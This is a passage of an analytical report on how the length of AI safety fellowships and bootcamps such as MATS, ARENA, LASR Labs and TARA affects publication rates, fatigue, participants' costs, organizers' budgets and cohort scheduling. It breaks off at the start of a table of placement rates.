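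About 75% of the fellows published a paper, a blog post, a collection of code or something similar. It is less clear how many got a paper accepted, because MATS reports the figure in two ways. In one place it says that 57% of those who published did so at a conference, which would be 43% of all fellows (0.75 × 0.57). Elsewhere it says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. Either way, at least four in ten fellows had no accepted paper after more than six months. Equal numbers of fellows fell short of, met and exceeded their own goals for the extension.

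The evidence comes from small samples. Sixteen fellows, most based in London, answered the survey at the end of the extension, and 18 took part in a survey and interviews about five months later. The surveys also did not cover anyone who finished a small project in ten weeks and left content, so the finding about momentum is best read as applying to fellows with ambitious or slow-moving projects, who are probably common at MATS, rather than to all fellows.

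The timing of conference deadlines may have contributed to the feeling. The NeurIPS deadline on 22 May came just over seven weeks into the extension, so a fellow who started in the ten-week program would have worked for about 17 weeks by then. In the second model, 65% of projects are finished after 17 weeks, compared with 25% after ten.

A larger dataset covers several cohorts. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis, counts how many fellows have at least one publication:

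| Cohort | Main program only | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

In every cohort, fellows who took an extension were more likely to have published. Mentors presumably try to endorse the fellows who were most likely to publish anyway, and if they succeed, the difference of 16 percentage points overestimates the effect of the extra months. It could also underestimate the effect, because the analysis counts one weak paper the same as three good ones.

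Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the ninth MATS cohort (14%) had a publication after roughly six months. Earlier cohorts have had up to two more years to publish, so this rate will probably rise and can't be compared directly with the rates in the table. But it suggests that few fellows leave the twelve-week program with a paper about to appear.

The Anthropic Fellows Program has tried longer periods from the start. For the first cohort, Anthropic planned six months at 40 hours a week and wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a research paper. Fellowships now last four months, and the goal is a public output such as a paper submission.

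In a later call for applications, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. This figure is probably better evidence of what fellows can do in six months than in four. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes it to the first cohort, which had 10 to 15 places and lasted six months, and a description of the program on a University of Chicago website limits it to "one of our earlier cohorts".

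Even for six months, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the length. Anthropic's fellows work with researchers at a leading AI company, who can steer them away from dead ends, and the company can choose from very strong applicants. The second model gives 89% for 26 weeks, but its inputs are invented, so the similarity to Anthropic's figure is a coincidence.

### Which stages coding agents shorten

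Each of the publication records above comes mostly from a time when AI agents could do less of the programming. If agents now do some stages of research much faster, fellows may finish in ten weeks what used to take thirteen.

The best long-term data come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the code changes each engineer completed. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI tools accounted for only part of this increase. The paper's main estimate is that they raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached by the end of the study. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting the tools at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically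 significant at the 5% level.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and in one analysis it reached 1.5 times its original level after three months and twice its original level after nine. A fellow who first tried a coding agent on arrival would therefore still be learning to use it when a thirteen-week program ended. But most fellows probably have some practice already. They also usually write new code, and the gains at the company were concentrated in newer projects (44%, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones).

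The extra code doubled the number of changes per reviewer, and the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, so the researchers found no sudden drop in quality.

At a fellowship, the mentor is the closest equivalent to a reviewer. If a fellow produces twice as many results but still has one hour a week with their mentor, each result gets half as much of the mentor's attention. This matters more in research than in the company's work, because code can run perfectly and still test the wrong thing. Fellows in large programs could ask each other or a research manager to check some results, but these people may not know the subject well enough to notice a flawed experiment.

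Kirgis and colleagues tested how far AI agents can get with research on their own. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

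| Stage | What the agents achieved | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approach | Reviewed the literature and proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own | One settled on a method after 5 hours, though it had planned 42 hours of exploration |
| Set-up | Solved every technical problem except one software bug | A person had to fix the bug |
| Experiments | Ran hundreds without help | Used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
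| Writing | Produced complete, formatted papers | Dense prose, and both papers exceeded the page limit |

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting but saw no substantial progress on the questions. AI reviewers had identified many of the same faults beforehand, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both projects finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of resources does not explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures.

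The experiment covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. It also sets a high standard, since many fellowship projects end as workshop papers. An AI system had already reached workshop level in 2025, when reviewers at an ICLR workshop scored one of its three papers above the acceptance threshold. As such systems improve, a workshop paper will become weaker evidence of what a fellow can do.

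A fellow working with an agent has an advantage over an agent working alone, because the fellow can choose the dataset and notice when an idea needs a fairer test. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this combination, and the evidence on it is limited. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, considers it very difficult to estimate accurately by experiment how much AI speeds up researchers. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports that Nanda thinks his MATS fellows already work far faster with AI assistance. The writer adds that AI is particularly helpful for interpretability projects. Nanda's view is reported second-hand, but as a mentor he has seen fellows work both with and without current tools.

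How much time agents save on a whole project depends on how much of it is engineering. Suppose a project takes 14 weeks, with six for engineering and eight for choosing the question, interpreting results, writing and waiting for experiments to run. If agents halve the engineering time, the project takes 11 weeks. Even if engineering took no time, the project would still take eight weeks.

In the second model, reducing the median completion time from 14 to 11 weeks raises the share of projects finished by week 10 from 25% to 42%, close to the 44% that would be finished in a thirteen-week program without agents. In a thirteen-week program, the same reduction raises the share from 44% to 63%. Fellows may instead use the time saved to take on a larger project or run more comparisons, and if everyone else does the same, reviewers will probably come to expect it.

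For the round starting in July 2026, LASR Labs added guidance on automating research to the list of support it offers teams. The January 2027 round will still last 13 weeks.

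## Fatigue, pace and recovery in full-time programs

Fellows can get more done in thirteen weeks by working longer days, and bootcamps can cover more by teaching faster, but only up to a point. Tired people get less done per hour, and people who fall behind in one lesson are less prepared for the next. A short program also leaves little time to make up for an illness or a failed experiment.

Bootcamps and fellowships strain people in different ways. ARENA participants work only about six hours a day, but they spend most of that time on something new. Research fellows may spend a week on one experiment, so they have less to absorb each day, but they can work much longer hours and do so for three months.

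### How people fall behind in a course

Suppose each day's exercises take someone seven and a half hours, but the timetable allows six. They fall an hour and a half behind each day and are seven and a half hours behind by Friday. Catching up in the evenings leaves less time to rest, and if tiredness slows them down, the next exercises take even longer. At TARA, the same person could finish the remaining hour and a half before the next Saturday.

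The harm depends on how much later lessons rely on earlier ones. In ARENA's second week, participants build a transformer before they search one for circuits, so someone who misunderstands the first lesson will struggle for the rest of the week. But the next subject, reinforcement learning, requires little knowledge of circuits, so they largely get a fresh start on Monday.

Two days of illness take up 20% of ARBOx's ten days, 8% of ARENA's 25 and 3% of the 60 working days in a twelve-week fellowship. Participants who are ill also miss lessons, whereas they can resume an individual research project when they recover. However, a one-week capstone leaves little time to repeat a failed experiment.

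### What ARENA's participants found too fast

In the eighth round, several participants found the interpretability week more intense than the others, and some said they and others had reached only about half of the intended material. The week had about nine days of material, so someone working at the expected speed would cover 56% of it in five days. Unfinished exercises are therefore a poor sign of who is struggling. They do more harm if participants skip something that the next day depends on, or work late because they think they should finish everything.

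ARENA reported that about ten of the 26 participants criticized the morning lectures, most often for being rushed, particularly in reinforcement learning. A similar number praised the lectures, and one considered them the most useful part of the day. Participants' prior knowledge of each subject varies widely, so a lecture that is too fast for one person may suit another.

The six ARENA participants who wanted a longer course mainly wanted time to review the material, organize what they had learned and catch up if they fell behind. Extra weeks would help them only if the program didn't fill those weeks with new material.

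Conditions outside the lessons probably made people more tired. London had several heatwaves during the course, and participants slept badly in rooms without air conditioning. Four also said the crowded office made it hard to concentrate.

One of the 27 people who started ARENA's eighth round left partway through. ARENA gives no reason, so the departure may have had nothing to do with exhaustion. The low dropout rate also doesn't prove that everyone else coped well, because someone exhausted in the fourth week of a free five-week course has good reason to finish the last week.

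### How hard research fellows work

Figures on fellows' hours and stress are hard to find. The public version of PIBBSS's report on its 2024 fellowship, for example, includes neither. MATS asked about work-life balance after its winter 2023–24 program, when many fellows lived and worked on the same campus in Berkeley. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 44 of the 56 respondents (79%) found the balance appropriate, eight (14%) said they had worked too much, and four (7%) said they had worked too little.

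The organizers had worried that living at the office would lead to overwork, but concluded that overwork had not been a significant problem. The question was about balance rather than hours, however, so a fellow who chose to work 60 hours a week could still call that appropriate.

One fellow's account suggests much longer hours than the 40 a week that MATS states. Kane (2026), in *The serious people are in War Mode*, estimates that most fellows in the winter 2026 program worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays, sometimes 14, and another 2 to 8 at the weekend. At 10 to 12 hours a weekday, that is 52 to 68 hours a week. Kane usually worked from about 9am to 11pm or midnight, with breaks, and found this "surprisingly sustainable". But most of the fellows he asked later disagreed with his estimate and told him he had worked longer than average. His account is therefore better evidence of what some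 fellows do than of what is typical.

Fellows have strong reasons to work long hours. They need their mentor's endorsement for an extension. Kane advises people without a research record to work as hard as they can, because a good reference will help them more than applying for jobs during the program. Rocket and colleagues warn that fellows may hide problems from the mentors who evaluate them.

MATS therefore has other staff whom fellows can talk to. One fellow realized while talking to their research manager that they were almost constantly sleep-deprived. Another said the community manager, who looks after fellows' wellbeing, had noticed they were overworked and told them to take a break.

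Some fellows struggled with motivation and productivity in the four-month extension in 2024, but MATS reports that all of them worked full-time and nobody dropped out. Fatigue may not have been the cause, because fellows saw their mentors less often during the extension, had less structure and were often unsure what they would do next. MATS doesn't say how many struggled, and its surveys were small.

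### How output changes with longer hours

The best-known evidence on long hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analyzed 122 weekly records of output from four groups of workers, whose average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 a week. Each hour beyond that added less than the one before, and total output peaked at about 63 hours.

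For weeks of 49 hours or more, Pencavel's estimates imply this approximate formula:

value of an extra hour = 1 − (H − 49) ÷ 13.9

H is the number of hours worked in the week, and a value of 1 means that the extra hour produces as much as an hour in a shorter week. At 56 hours, an extra hour produces half as much, and at 60 hours about a fifth. Adding up these values gives the total output:

| Hours worked in a week | Output, in hours at the normal rate |
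|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 49 | 49 |
| 56 | 54 |
| 60 | 56 |
| 63 | 56 |
| 70 | 54 |

If these figures applied to research, a fellow who went from 49 to 60 hours a week would gain only about 7 hours' worth of output from 11 extra hours of work. At 68 hours, the top of Kane's range, a fellow would produce no more than at 58 hours.

Part of the loss came from working without a day off. Output was about 10% lower in weeks with Sunday work than in other weeks of equal hours. When Pencavel estimated the effect of Sunday work separately, output peaked at 68 hours instead of 63. By these estimates, 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven. A fellow who wants to work long hours may therefore lose less by working late on weekdays than by giving up the whole weekend.

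Long weeks could also reduce output later. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel used the munitions records to examine whether people who work a long week have too little time to recover before the next. Such an effect would matter more in a three-month fellowship than in a five-week course, because tiredness has more weeks to build up.

The factory evidence is only a rough guide to research work. The workers did repetitive manual jobs in wartime, and nobody assigned their hours at random. Pencavel found no clear decline in output per hour in separate data on 43 individual women who worked up to 63 hours a week. The records could also understate fatigue, because people who were off sick do not appear in them.

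Fatigue may affect research in ways that are hard to measure. A tired fellow might write code at the usual speed but misread a result and spend the next week on the wrong experiment. But a fellow who is at the office for twelve hours may spend some of that time waiting for a model to train, which is less tiring than factory work.

More recent evidence comes from a call center. According to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) used 33,123 daily records to compare longer and shorter days worked by the same employees. When employees worked 1% longer, they handled about 0.9% more calls, and there was no threshold beyond which output rose much more slowly. This study was not an experiment either. Answering calls is closer to office work than making shells is, but unlike research, it doesn't require people to choose a question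 or interpret an unclear result.

ARENA's participants do only about 30 hours of taught work a week, so neither study is a reason to shorten its days. The program is hard because they have to learn so much in those hours.

### The case for immersion

Full-time programs also free people from distractions. Participants in ARENA's eighth round rated the value of working in its London office at 9.4 out of 10 on average. One said that being in a new setting for five weeks "creates an atmosphere of purpose and focus". Another could concentrate completely on the course because ARENA took care of food and housing.

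MATS also relieved fellows of many everyday tasks. Kane no longer had to cook, shop for groceries or find a place to live, and the program provided $25 each for lunch and dinner. Suppose these tasks and commuting normally take someone 12 hours a week. Without them, a fellow could work 52 hours and have as much free time as someone at home with a 40-hour job. Weekly hours therefore overstate how much harder a residential program is. A typical TARA participant with a full-time job works 51 hours a week in total and still has to do housework, so a part-time program can be more tiring than a full-time one.

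People who spend most of the day together also exchange useful information. Kane avoided two dead ends because other fellows mentioned over dinner that somebody was already working on the same ideas. A shared purpose may make long hours easier. Kane thought many people at MATS worked hard because they took the dangers of AI seriously, not for money or promotion.

However, he noticed that people in this state lost interest in almost everything else. A commenter on his account doubted that anyone could keep it up for years, and feared that working this way would make it harder to judge whether a project was worth doing. That would be a serious problem in research, where a fellow may need to abandon a project after weeks of work. Another commenter thought long hours lead to burnout only if people work out of guilt or pressure instead of enjoyment, but neither commenter offered data.

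Participants mostly praise the people, the setting and the freedom from chores, and organizers could keep all three while teaching more slowly. But a slower course has to cover less material or run for more weeks.

### Ways to reduce the strain

Better sleep is one of the few remedies for fatigue that take no time away from teaching. ARENA now considers air conditioning a requirement for summer courses and wants housing closer to the office. This may cost more, because demand for group housing in London is high in summer.

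ARENA's optional first week helps people with a weaker background catch up before the harder material begins. It takes five more days of participants' time, and ARENA has to pay for another week of food and housing. It does not slow the pace of the later weeks.

Participants suggested several ways to improve the lectures. Lengthening each lecture by half an hour would take 10 hours from pair programming over 20 taught days, or 7% to 9% of the working time. Asking people to read the material beforehand would leave more of the session for questions, but would probably move work into the evening. A short outline sent the night before would take participants little time to read, but staff would have to write it.

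For the hardest days, ARENA is considering group drop-in sessions in the afternoon and individual appointments with teaching assistants. If all 26 participants booked 15 minutes, the appointments would take six and a half hours of the assistants' time and leave participants less time for that day's exercises.

A catch-up day helps people who have fallen behind. The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp had one after every five-day block. If ARENA did the same in its four taught weeks, it would have to drop a fifth of the material or add four days. People who had kept up could use the time to rest or to get some spaced practice by reviewing earlier lessons.

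Fellowships can reduce fellows' workload by cutting events. In winter 2023–24, MATS held weekly discussions on AI safety strategy. One fellow spent about half a day on each, including the reading, or roughly 10% of a 40-hour week. That fellow suggested holding more of them early in the program, before deadlines approached. About 57% of fellows wanted fewer discussions, and Rocket and colleagues planned to make them voluntary. Fellows who skip them have more time for research but learn less about the rest of the field and meet fewer people.

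Support staff require money rather than fellows' time. The median fellow thought meetings with a research manager had given them 10 more productive hours over the ten weeks, or 2.5% of 400 hours. The median fellow reported gaining no productive hours from the community manager's help, but fellows together reported gaining 170, so it made a large difference to a few.

A break before an extension gives fellows time to recover from the main program. In 2024, MATS fellows had 16 free days between the end of the main program on 15 March and the start of the extension on 1 April, and they could choose to start later. MATS doesn't describe this gap as a rest, and some fellows may have kept working. At that winter's stipend of $30 an hour, two paid weeks off would have cost $2,400 per fellow. A break also leaves less time for research, which matters especially before a deadline. For a fellow who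 wanted to submit to NeurIPS by 22 May, those 16 days were nearly a quarter of the time left after the main program.

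## What a program's length costs participants and organizers

Most AI safety programs charge no fees, but participants still pay with their time. Economists call this the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. For a training program, it has four parts:

cost = lost earnings − stipend + earnings lost while finding the next job + value of the study, research or family time given up

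The first three are sums of money. The fourth is hard to measure in money, but it may be the largest for a student or a parent.

### An engineer on £60,000 a year

Suppose a software engineer in the UK earns £60,000 a year and resigns to join LASR Labs, which lasts 13 weeks and pays a stipend of £11,000. The engineer loses a quarter of a year's pay, or £15,000, of which the stipend replaces all but £4,000. If finding the next job takes another ten weeks, that costs about £11,500 more (60,000 × 10 ÷ 52), for a total loss of about £15,500 before tax.

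The job search accounts for about three quarters of this total, and its length is the least certain number in the example. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, an engineer describes finding a policy job three months after quitting, despite expecting it to take a few years. At three months, the search would cost £15,000 and the total would be £19,000. Some people don't need to search. Six of the 26 participants who completed ARENA's eighth round had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, and according to ARENA, all six had received their offers before the course began.

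The same engineer's costs differ between programs, and they depend heavily on whether the employer keeps the job open:

| Program | How the engineer gets the time | Lost pay | Stipend | Job search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOx, 2 weeks | Annual leave | £0 | none assumed | £0 | £0, plus ten days of holiday |
| ARENA, 5 weeks | Unpaid leave | £5,800 | £0 | £0 | £5,800 |
| ARENA, 5 weeks | Resignation | £5,800 | £0 | £11,500 | £17,300 |
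| LASR Labs, 13 weeks | Unpaid leave | £15,000 | £11,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
| LASR Labs, 13 weeks | Resignation | £15,000 | £11,000 | £11,500 | £15,500 |

ARENA covers travel and accommodation but pays no stipend. An engineer who has to resign to attend either program therefore loses more money by spending five weeks there than by spending 13 weeks at LASR Labs, which does pay one. For people with a salary, the stipend and the employer's willingness to grant leave can matter more than the number of weeks.

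Stipends also replace a smaller share of pay for people who earn more. In autumn 2026, MATS pays $5,000 a month, equivalent to $60,000 a year, and covers housing, meals and travel. Someone who normally earns $60,000 a year loses no pay over the ten weeks, while someone who earns $150,000 loses about $17,300. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week, according to Built In, which is more than either salary.

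### Why the cost rises in steps

Each extra week costs an employee another week's pay until the program is longer than the leave they can get. A two-week program may fit into annual leave, which for full-time employees in the UK is at least 28 days a year, including public holidays. A five-week program usually requires unpaid leave, which an employer can refuse. A thirteen-week program often requires resigning, which adds the cost of a job search.

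Organizers can do little about the rules at a participant's workplace, but they can give people more time to negotiate by sending decisions earlier. ARENA sent its decisions for the eighth round on 15 April 2026 and began the course on 25 May, almost six weeks later. An employee with a three-month notice period could not have finished it in that time. MATS planned to send offers for its January 2027 program in early to mid-November, nine to eleven weeks before the start.

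A longer program can also require a different visa. For an earlier cohort, MATS told applicants that people from countries in the US visa waiver scheme could stay for up to 90 days, and people with a B-1 visa for up to 180. A twelve-week program takes 84 days, so extending it by more than six days would exceed the waiver's limit. MATS now provides J-1 visas to participants from abroad, according to its *Winter 2026*.

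Applying also takes time, about as much for a short program as for a long one with the same tests. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 17.5 hours of work on a successful application to the Astra Fellowship, including seven hours on a work test and five on a research assessment. That is 3% of the hours in a 13-week fellowship but would be 22% of the hours in a two-week bootcamp. Unsuccessful applicants spend this time without getting a place, so a short program needs a short application process to be worth applying for.

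### Students, PhD candidates and parents

How much a program disrupts a student's studies depends on term dates. Lester noted that OAISI can fit ARBOx into the two weeks between New Year and the start of the Oxford term. OAISI also ran an earlier round in July. Students can attend in either period without missing any teaching. A five-week course starting in early January would overlap with about three of the term's eight weeks. A student who could not catch up afterwards might have to suspend their studies and graduate a year late.

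Students can fit a fellowship into their summer break if the dates match. The MATS summer 2026 program ran for twelve weeks from June to August, when most students are free. The LASR Labs round that ends on 16 October 2026 is a week longer but runs past the start of most autumn terms. A student who joins a summer program may give up an internship. At an assumed £500 a week, twelve weeks of internship pay come to £6,000, which a typical fellowship stipend would cover, but the student also loses the chance of a job offer from that employer.

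PhD candidates have fewer fixed dates, and a fellowship mainly takes time from their thesis. Thirteen weeks is about 7% of a three-and-a-half-year PhD, and five weeks is less than 3%. If a university paused a PhD stipend of £20,000 a year, the candidate would lose £5,000 over 13 weeks and receive £11,000 from LASR Labs, for a net gain of £6,000. They would finish the thesis about three months later, though the delay could be much shorter if the fellowship produces a paper that fits into the thesis.

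A residential program can be impossible for parents, whatever the stipend, because somebody has to look after the children. Grandparents or a partner may be able to take over for two weeks but not for 13. Gardner-Challis and Castaing write that they designed TARA for people who cannot put their career or studies on hold or "leave their families for months at a time". But TARA's sessions are on Saturdays, when schools are closed, and childcare for all 105 hours would cost £1,575 at an assumed £15 an hour. Weekday sessions might be cheaper for parents of school-age children, but they would clash with a normal job.

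Part-time places at a full-time fellowship may help some of these people. MATS sometimes allows a reduced load of 20 hours a week. A fellow on that schedule could keep a half-time job, if their employer offered one, and avoid the job search that makes up most of the engineer's cost.

### People who decline a place

The number of people who turn down an offer gives some idea of how often these costs are too high. ARENA's report on its eighth round gives two different figures. According to its section on selection, ARENA selected 35 people, eight of whom could not attend because of "a mixture of personal circumstances". According to its summary, ARENA made 30 offers and had an intake of 27, which would mean that only three people declined. Both figures would be correct if ARENA made 30 offers and then selected five more people to replace some of those who dropped out, but the report does not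 explain the difference.

So 10% (3 of 30) or 23% (8 of 35) of people did not take their place. Five weeks away from home probably contributed, but "personal circumstances" could also include illness, a visa problem or a better offer. ARENA does not say how many people would have come to a shorter course.

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp made 13 offers and nobody declined, perhaps because only one week was on site. With so few offers, this could also be chance. If each person had a 90% chance of accepting, all 13 would accept about a quarter of the time.

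Most people for whom a program is too long presumably never apply, so participants' occupations give only indirect evidence of whom length deters. Only two of the 26 ARENA participants came from jobs in software engineering or cybersecurity, while eight were doctoral students and eight came from AI safety work or another fellowship. ARENA put six in an "other" category, so a few more may have had ordinary jobs. This mix is consistent with doctoral students and people between fellowships finding it easier to take the time. However, earlier rounds lasted about as long and had more mid-career software engineers, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

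### Whether short timelines make training more costly

Some people in the field think AI could transform the world within a few years. If they are right, three months of training use up a noticeable part of the time a researcher has left to make a difference. People disagree about how AI timelines, or forecasts of when such a transformation will happen, should affect training.

Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argued for urgency in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. He cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who forecast a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Todd advises people to move into work on AI risks within months, through a crash course, a portfolio project and many applications. But he does not think everyone should plan for the earliest date, since a new graduate has much less influence today than a senior official.

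In an older forum post, *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam considers becoming an engineer instead of doing a PhD as planned, because a PhD would take four to five years. The student put the chance of human-level AI within 15 years at about 50%.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about catastrophic risks, gives the best-developed reply in *Broad timelines* (2026). He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years and puts his median date at 2038. A project that takes five years to produce results, such as a book, therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. He lists completing a PhD, changing careers and training students among the slow investments that can be very valuable if there is time. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* adds that such investments compound, because today's researchers can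 mentor new ones.

Ord also says that waiting has a cost even if AI does not arrive soon. Few people work on AI safety now, and more probably will later, so the same work may be worth more today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. A commenter on his essay argues that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They think short timelines are riskier and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer.

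*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* compares the two strategies with invented numbers. Getting into research as fast as possible is worth 5 units if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium. Staying in education and building foundations is worth 0 if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. With equal chances, the expected values are:

fast entry: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

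foundations first: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

Fast entry would be better only if the chance of short timelines were above 91%. But this result depends almost entirely on valuing good foundations at 50 units. If they were worth 5 units instead, and short and long timelines were equally likely, their expected value would be 2.5 and fast entry would be better.

These arguments mostly concern choices that take years, and they matter much less for programs that take weeks. Suppose someone could start useful research today, and that their work will matter for another R weeks. If they spend L weeks in training and do nothing useful during that time, they have R − L weeks left. To make up for the delay, the training has to raise the value of each remaining week by at least:

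L ÷ (R − L)

The table uses the commenter's two dates and Ord's median, which is about 12 years away:

| Time spent in training | 2.5 years left | 5 years left | 12 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 weeks | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 13 weeks | 11% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| 4 years | impossible | 400% | 50% |

Even with only two and a half years left, a five-week course makes up for the delay if the participant is 4% more productive afterwards. Choosing five weeks over two is therefore easy to justify on any of these timelines, as long as the extra weeks teach something useful. A four-year PhD is a much bigger risk, so the master's student was right to treat timelines as important when deciding whether to do one.

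The formula probably overstates what participants give up by doing fellowships and PhDs, because they do research during them. It also assumes that participants could otherwise start useful work immediately. Someone who cannot get an AI safety job without training loses nothing by training first. However, a slow part-time course can delay participants more than its hours suggest. If they have to finish TARA before they can apply for research jobs, it delays them by 14 weeks, one week more than LASR Labs, although TARA takes far fewer hours.

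### What each participant costs the organizers

Organizers pay some costs, such as food, housing, desks and teaching staff, for every week of a program. Other costs, such as travel and selection, arise once per participant, however long the program is.

Published figures leave out so much that they can give only a rough comparison:

| Program | Cost per participant | Per week | What the figure covers |
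|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, 2025 | A$899 | A$64 | Everything except the organizers' time |
| LASR Labs | £11,000 | £846 | Stipend only |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $30,000 | $3,000 | Stipend and computing budget only |

The MATS figure combines the stipend with a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Lengthening the program from ten weeks to twelve for a cohort of 120 fellows would cost $720,000 in these two items (120 fellows × 2 weeks × $3,000), if fellows spend the whole computing budget. Housing, meals and staff would add more.

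TARA's first round cost A$18,880 in total, below its budget of A$22,856. It used free venues and employed one remote teaching assistant. The organizers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and they warn that the cost per participant "would otherwise be much higher". One of them estimated that the format is 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships, and that the first round might have been more than 20 times cheaper. If both estimates are based on the same in-person cost of about A$18,000 per participant, TARA with paid organizers would cost roughly A$1,200 to A$3,600 per participant.

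Adding a participant to that round would have cost only A$382, because the largest expenses were fixed. With 26 participants instead of 21, the average cost per participant would have fallen from A$899 to about A$800. The average would rise again once the course grew enough to need another assistant, but TARA's report does not give that size.

There is no comparable figure for ARENA. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of £817,200 to ARENA without specifying how many rounds it would pay for. That would be about £30,000 per participant if it paid for one round of 27 people, or about £10,000 if it paid for three rounds of that size.

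Teaching staff are one reason full-time courses cost more. ARENA's eighth round had a program lead, an operations lead, a head teaching assistant and three other assistants who took turns. If three assistants were in the room for eight hours a day, each of the 26 participants had about 55 minutes of assistant time a day. TARA's one assistant provided about 21 minutes per participant on a Saturday. ARENA would then have used about 13 times as much assistant time per person each week, partly because it taught on five days instead of one.

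Research programs depend more on mentors. If 120 MATS fellows each get the minimum of one hour with a mentor a week, a ten-week program needs 1,200 mentor hours and a twelve-week program needs 1,440. Programs that put fellows in teams need fewer mentor hours, since a mentor can advise four people in one meeting.

One-off work, such as reviewing applications, takes more staff time per program week when a program is very short. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, or 18 for each place. If staff spent an average of half an hour on each application, they would spend nine hours for every fellow admitted. That is less than an hour per week of a twelve-week fellowship, but four and a half hours per week of a two-week course with as many applicants for each place.

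An example with invented numbers shows the choice this creates. Suppose choosing a participant and paying for their travel costs £2,000, and each week costs £1,000. A budget of £210,000 then pays for:

| Length | Cost per participant | Cost per week | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | £4,000 | £2,000 | 52 |
| 5 weeks | £7,000 | £1,400 | 30 |
| 13 weeks | £15,000 | £1,154 | 14 |

The longest program costs the least per week of training, and the shortest reaches the most people. Funders who want finished research would look at the cost per week, while those who want to find out who is suited to the field would look at the cost per person.

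### How length limits the number of cohorts

A program's length limits how many cohorts it can run each year with the same office and staff. Three ten-week cohorts leave 22 weeks of the year free, or just over seven weeks between cohorts if the breaks are even. Three twelve-week cohorts leave 16 weeks free, or just over five between cohorts. Four ten-week cohorts a year would be feasible, with three weeks between them, but four twelve-week cohorts would have only one week between them.

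MATS runs twelve-week programs in summer and winter and a ten-week program in autumn. Together they take 34 weeks and leave 18 weeks of the year free. MATS does not give this schedule as a reason for the shorter autumn program.

Running more cohorts can increase capacity even if each is shorter. With 120 fellows per cohort, two twelve-week cohorts train 240 people and provide 2,880 fellow-weeks of research. Three ten-week cohorts train 360 people (50% more) and provide 3,600 fellow-weeks (25% more). They also need 25% more mentor hours, and mentors who take part in every cohort have less time for their own work.

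Staff still have work to do in the weeks between programs. MATS set the application deadline for winter 2027 at 6 September 2026 and planned to evaluate applicants until early November, so staff would be choosing one cohort while supporting another. Fellows on an extension may also need desks and support during these weeks.

ARENA's three rounds in 2026 take 15 weeks, leaving 37 without a course. But ARENA opened applications for the eighth round on 24 February, 13 weeks before the five-week course started, so preparation took more than twice as long as the course. In the discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, Hindmarch said that teaching assistants limit ARENA's growth but are not the main constraint. Shortening the course to four weeks would free three weeks a year but would not reduce the work of selecting each cohort.

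As an alternative to fixed cohorts, MATS advertises a residency for up to 30 people a year, with three application windows, rolling start dates and an individual schedule for each resident. Someone with a three-month notice period or a thesis deadline can start when they are free. Organizers don't have to empty and refill an office on a single day, but staff have to plan for each resident separately, and residents who arrive at different times have less of a shared cohort.

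## What career outcomes can show about program length

People who give up a salary to attend a program usually hope it will lead to a job in AI safety, and funders hope so too. Longer programs might justify their extra cost if they got more people into jobs. Ranking published success rates by program length would be misleading, because programs define success differently and their participants' prospects differed before they arrived.

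### What the published figures count

MATS, LASR Labs and TARA give placement rates in their calls for applications, and ARENA gives one in its report on the eighth round:

| Program | Length | Rate | People counted | Follow-up | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, usually plus an extension | About 80% | Not given | Not given | Working directly in AI safety or security now |
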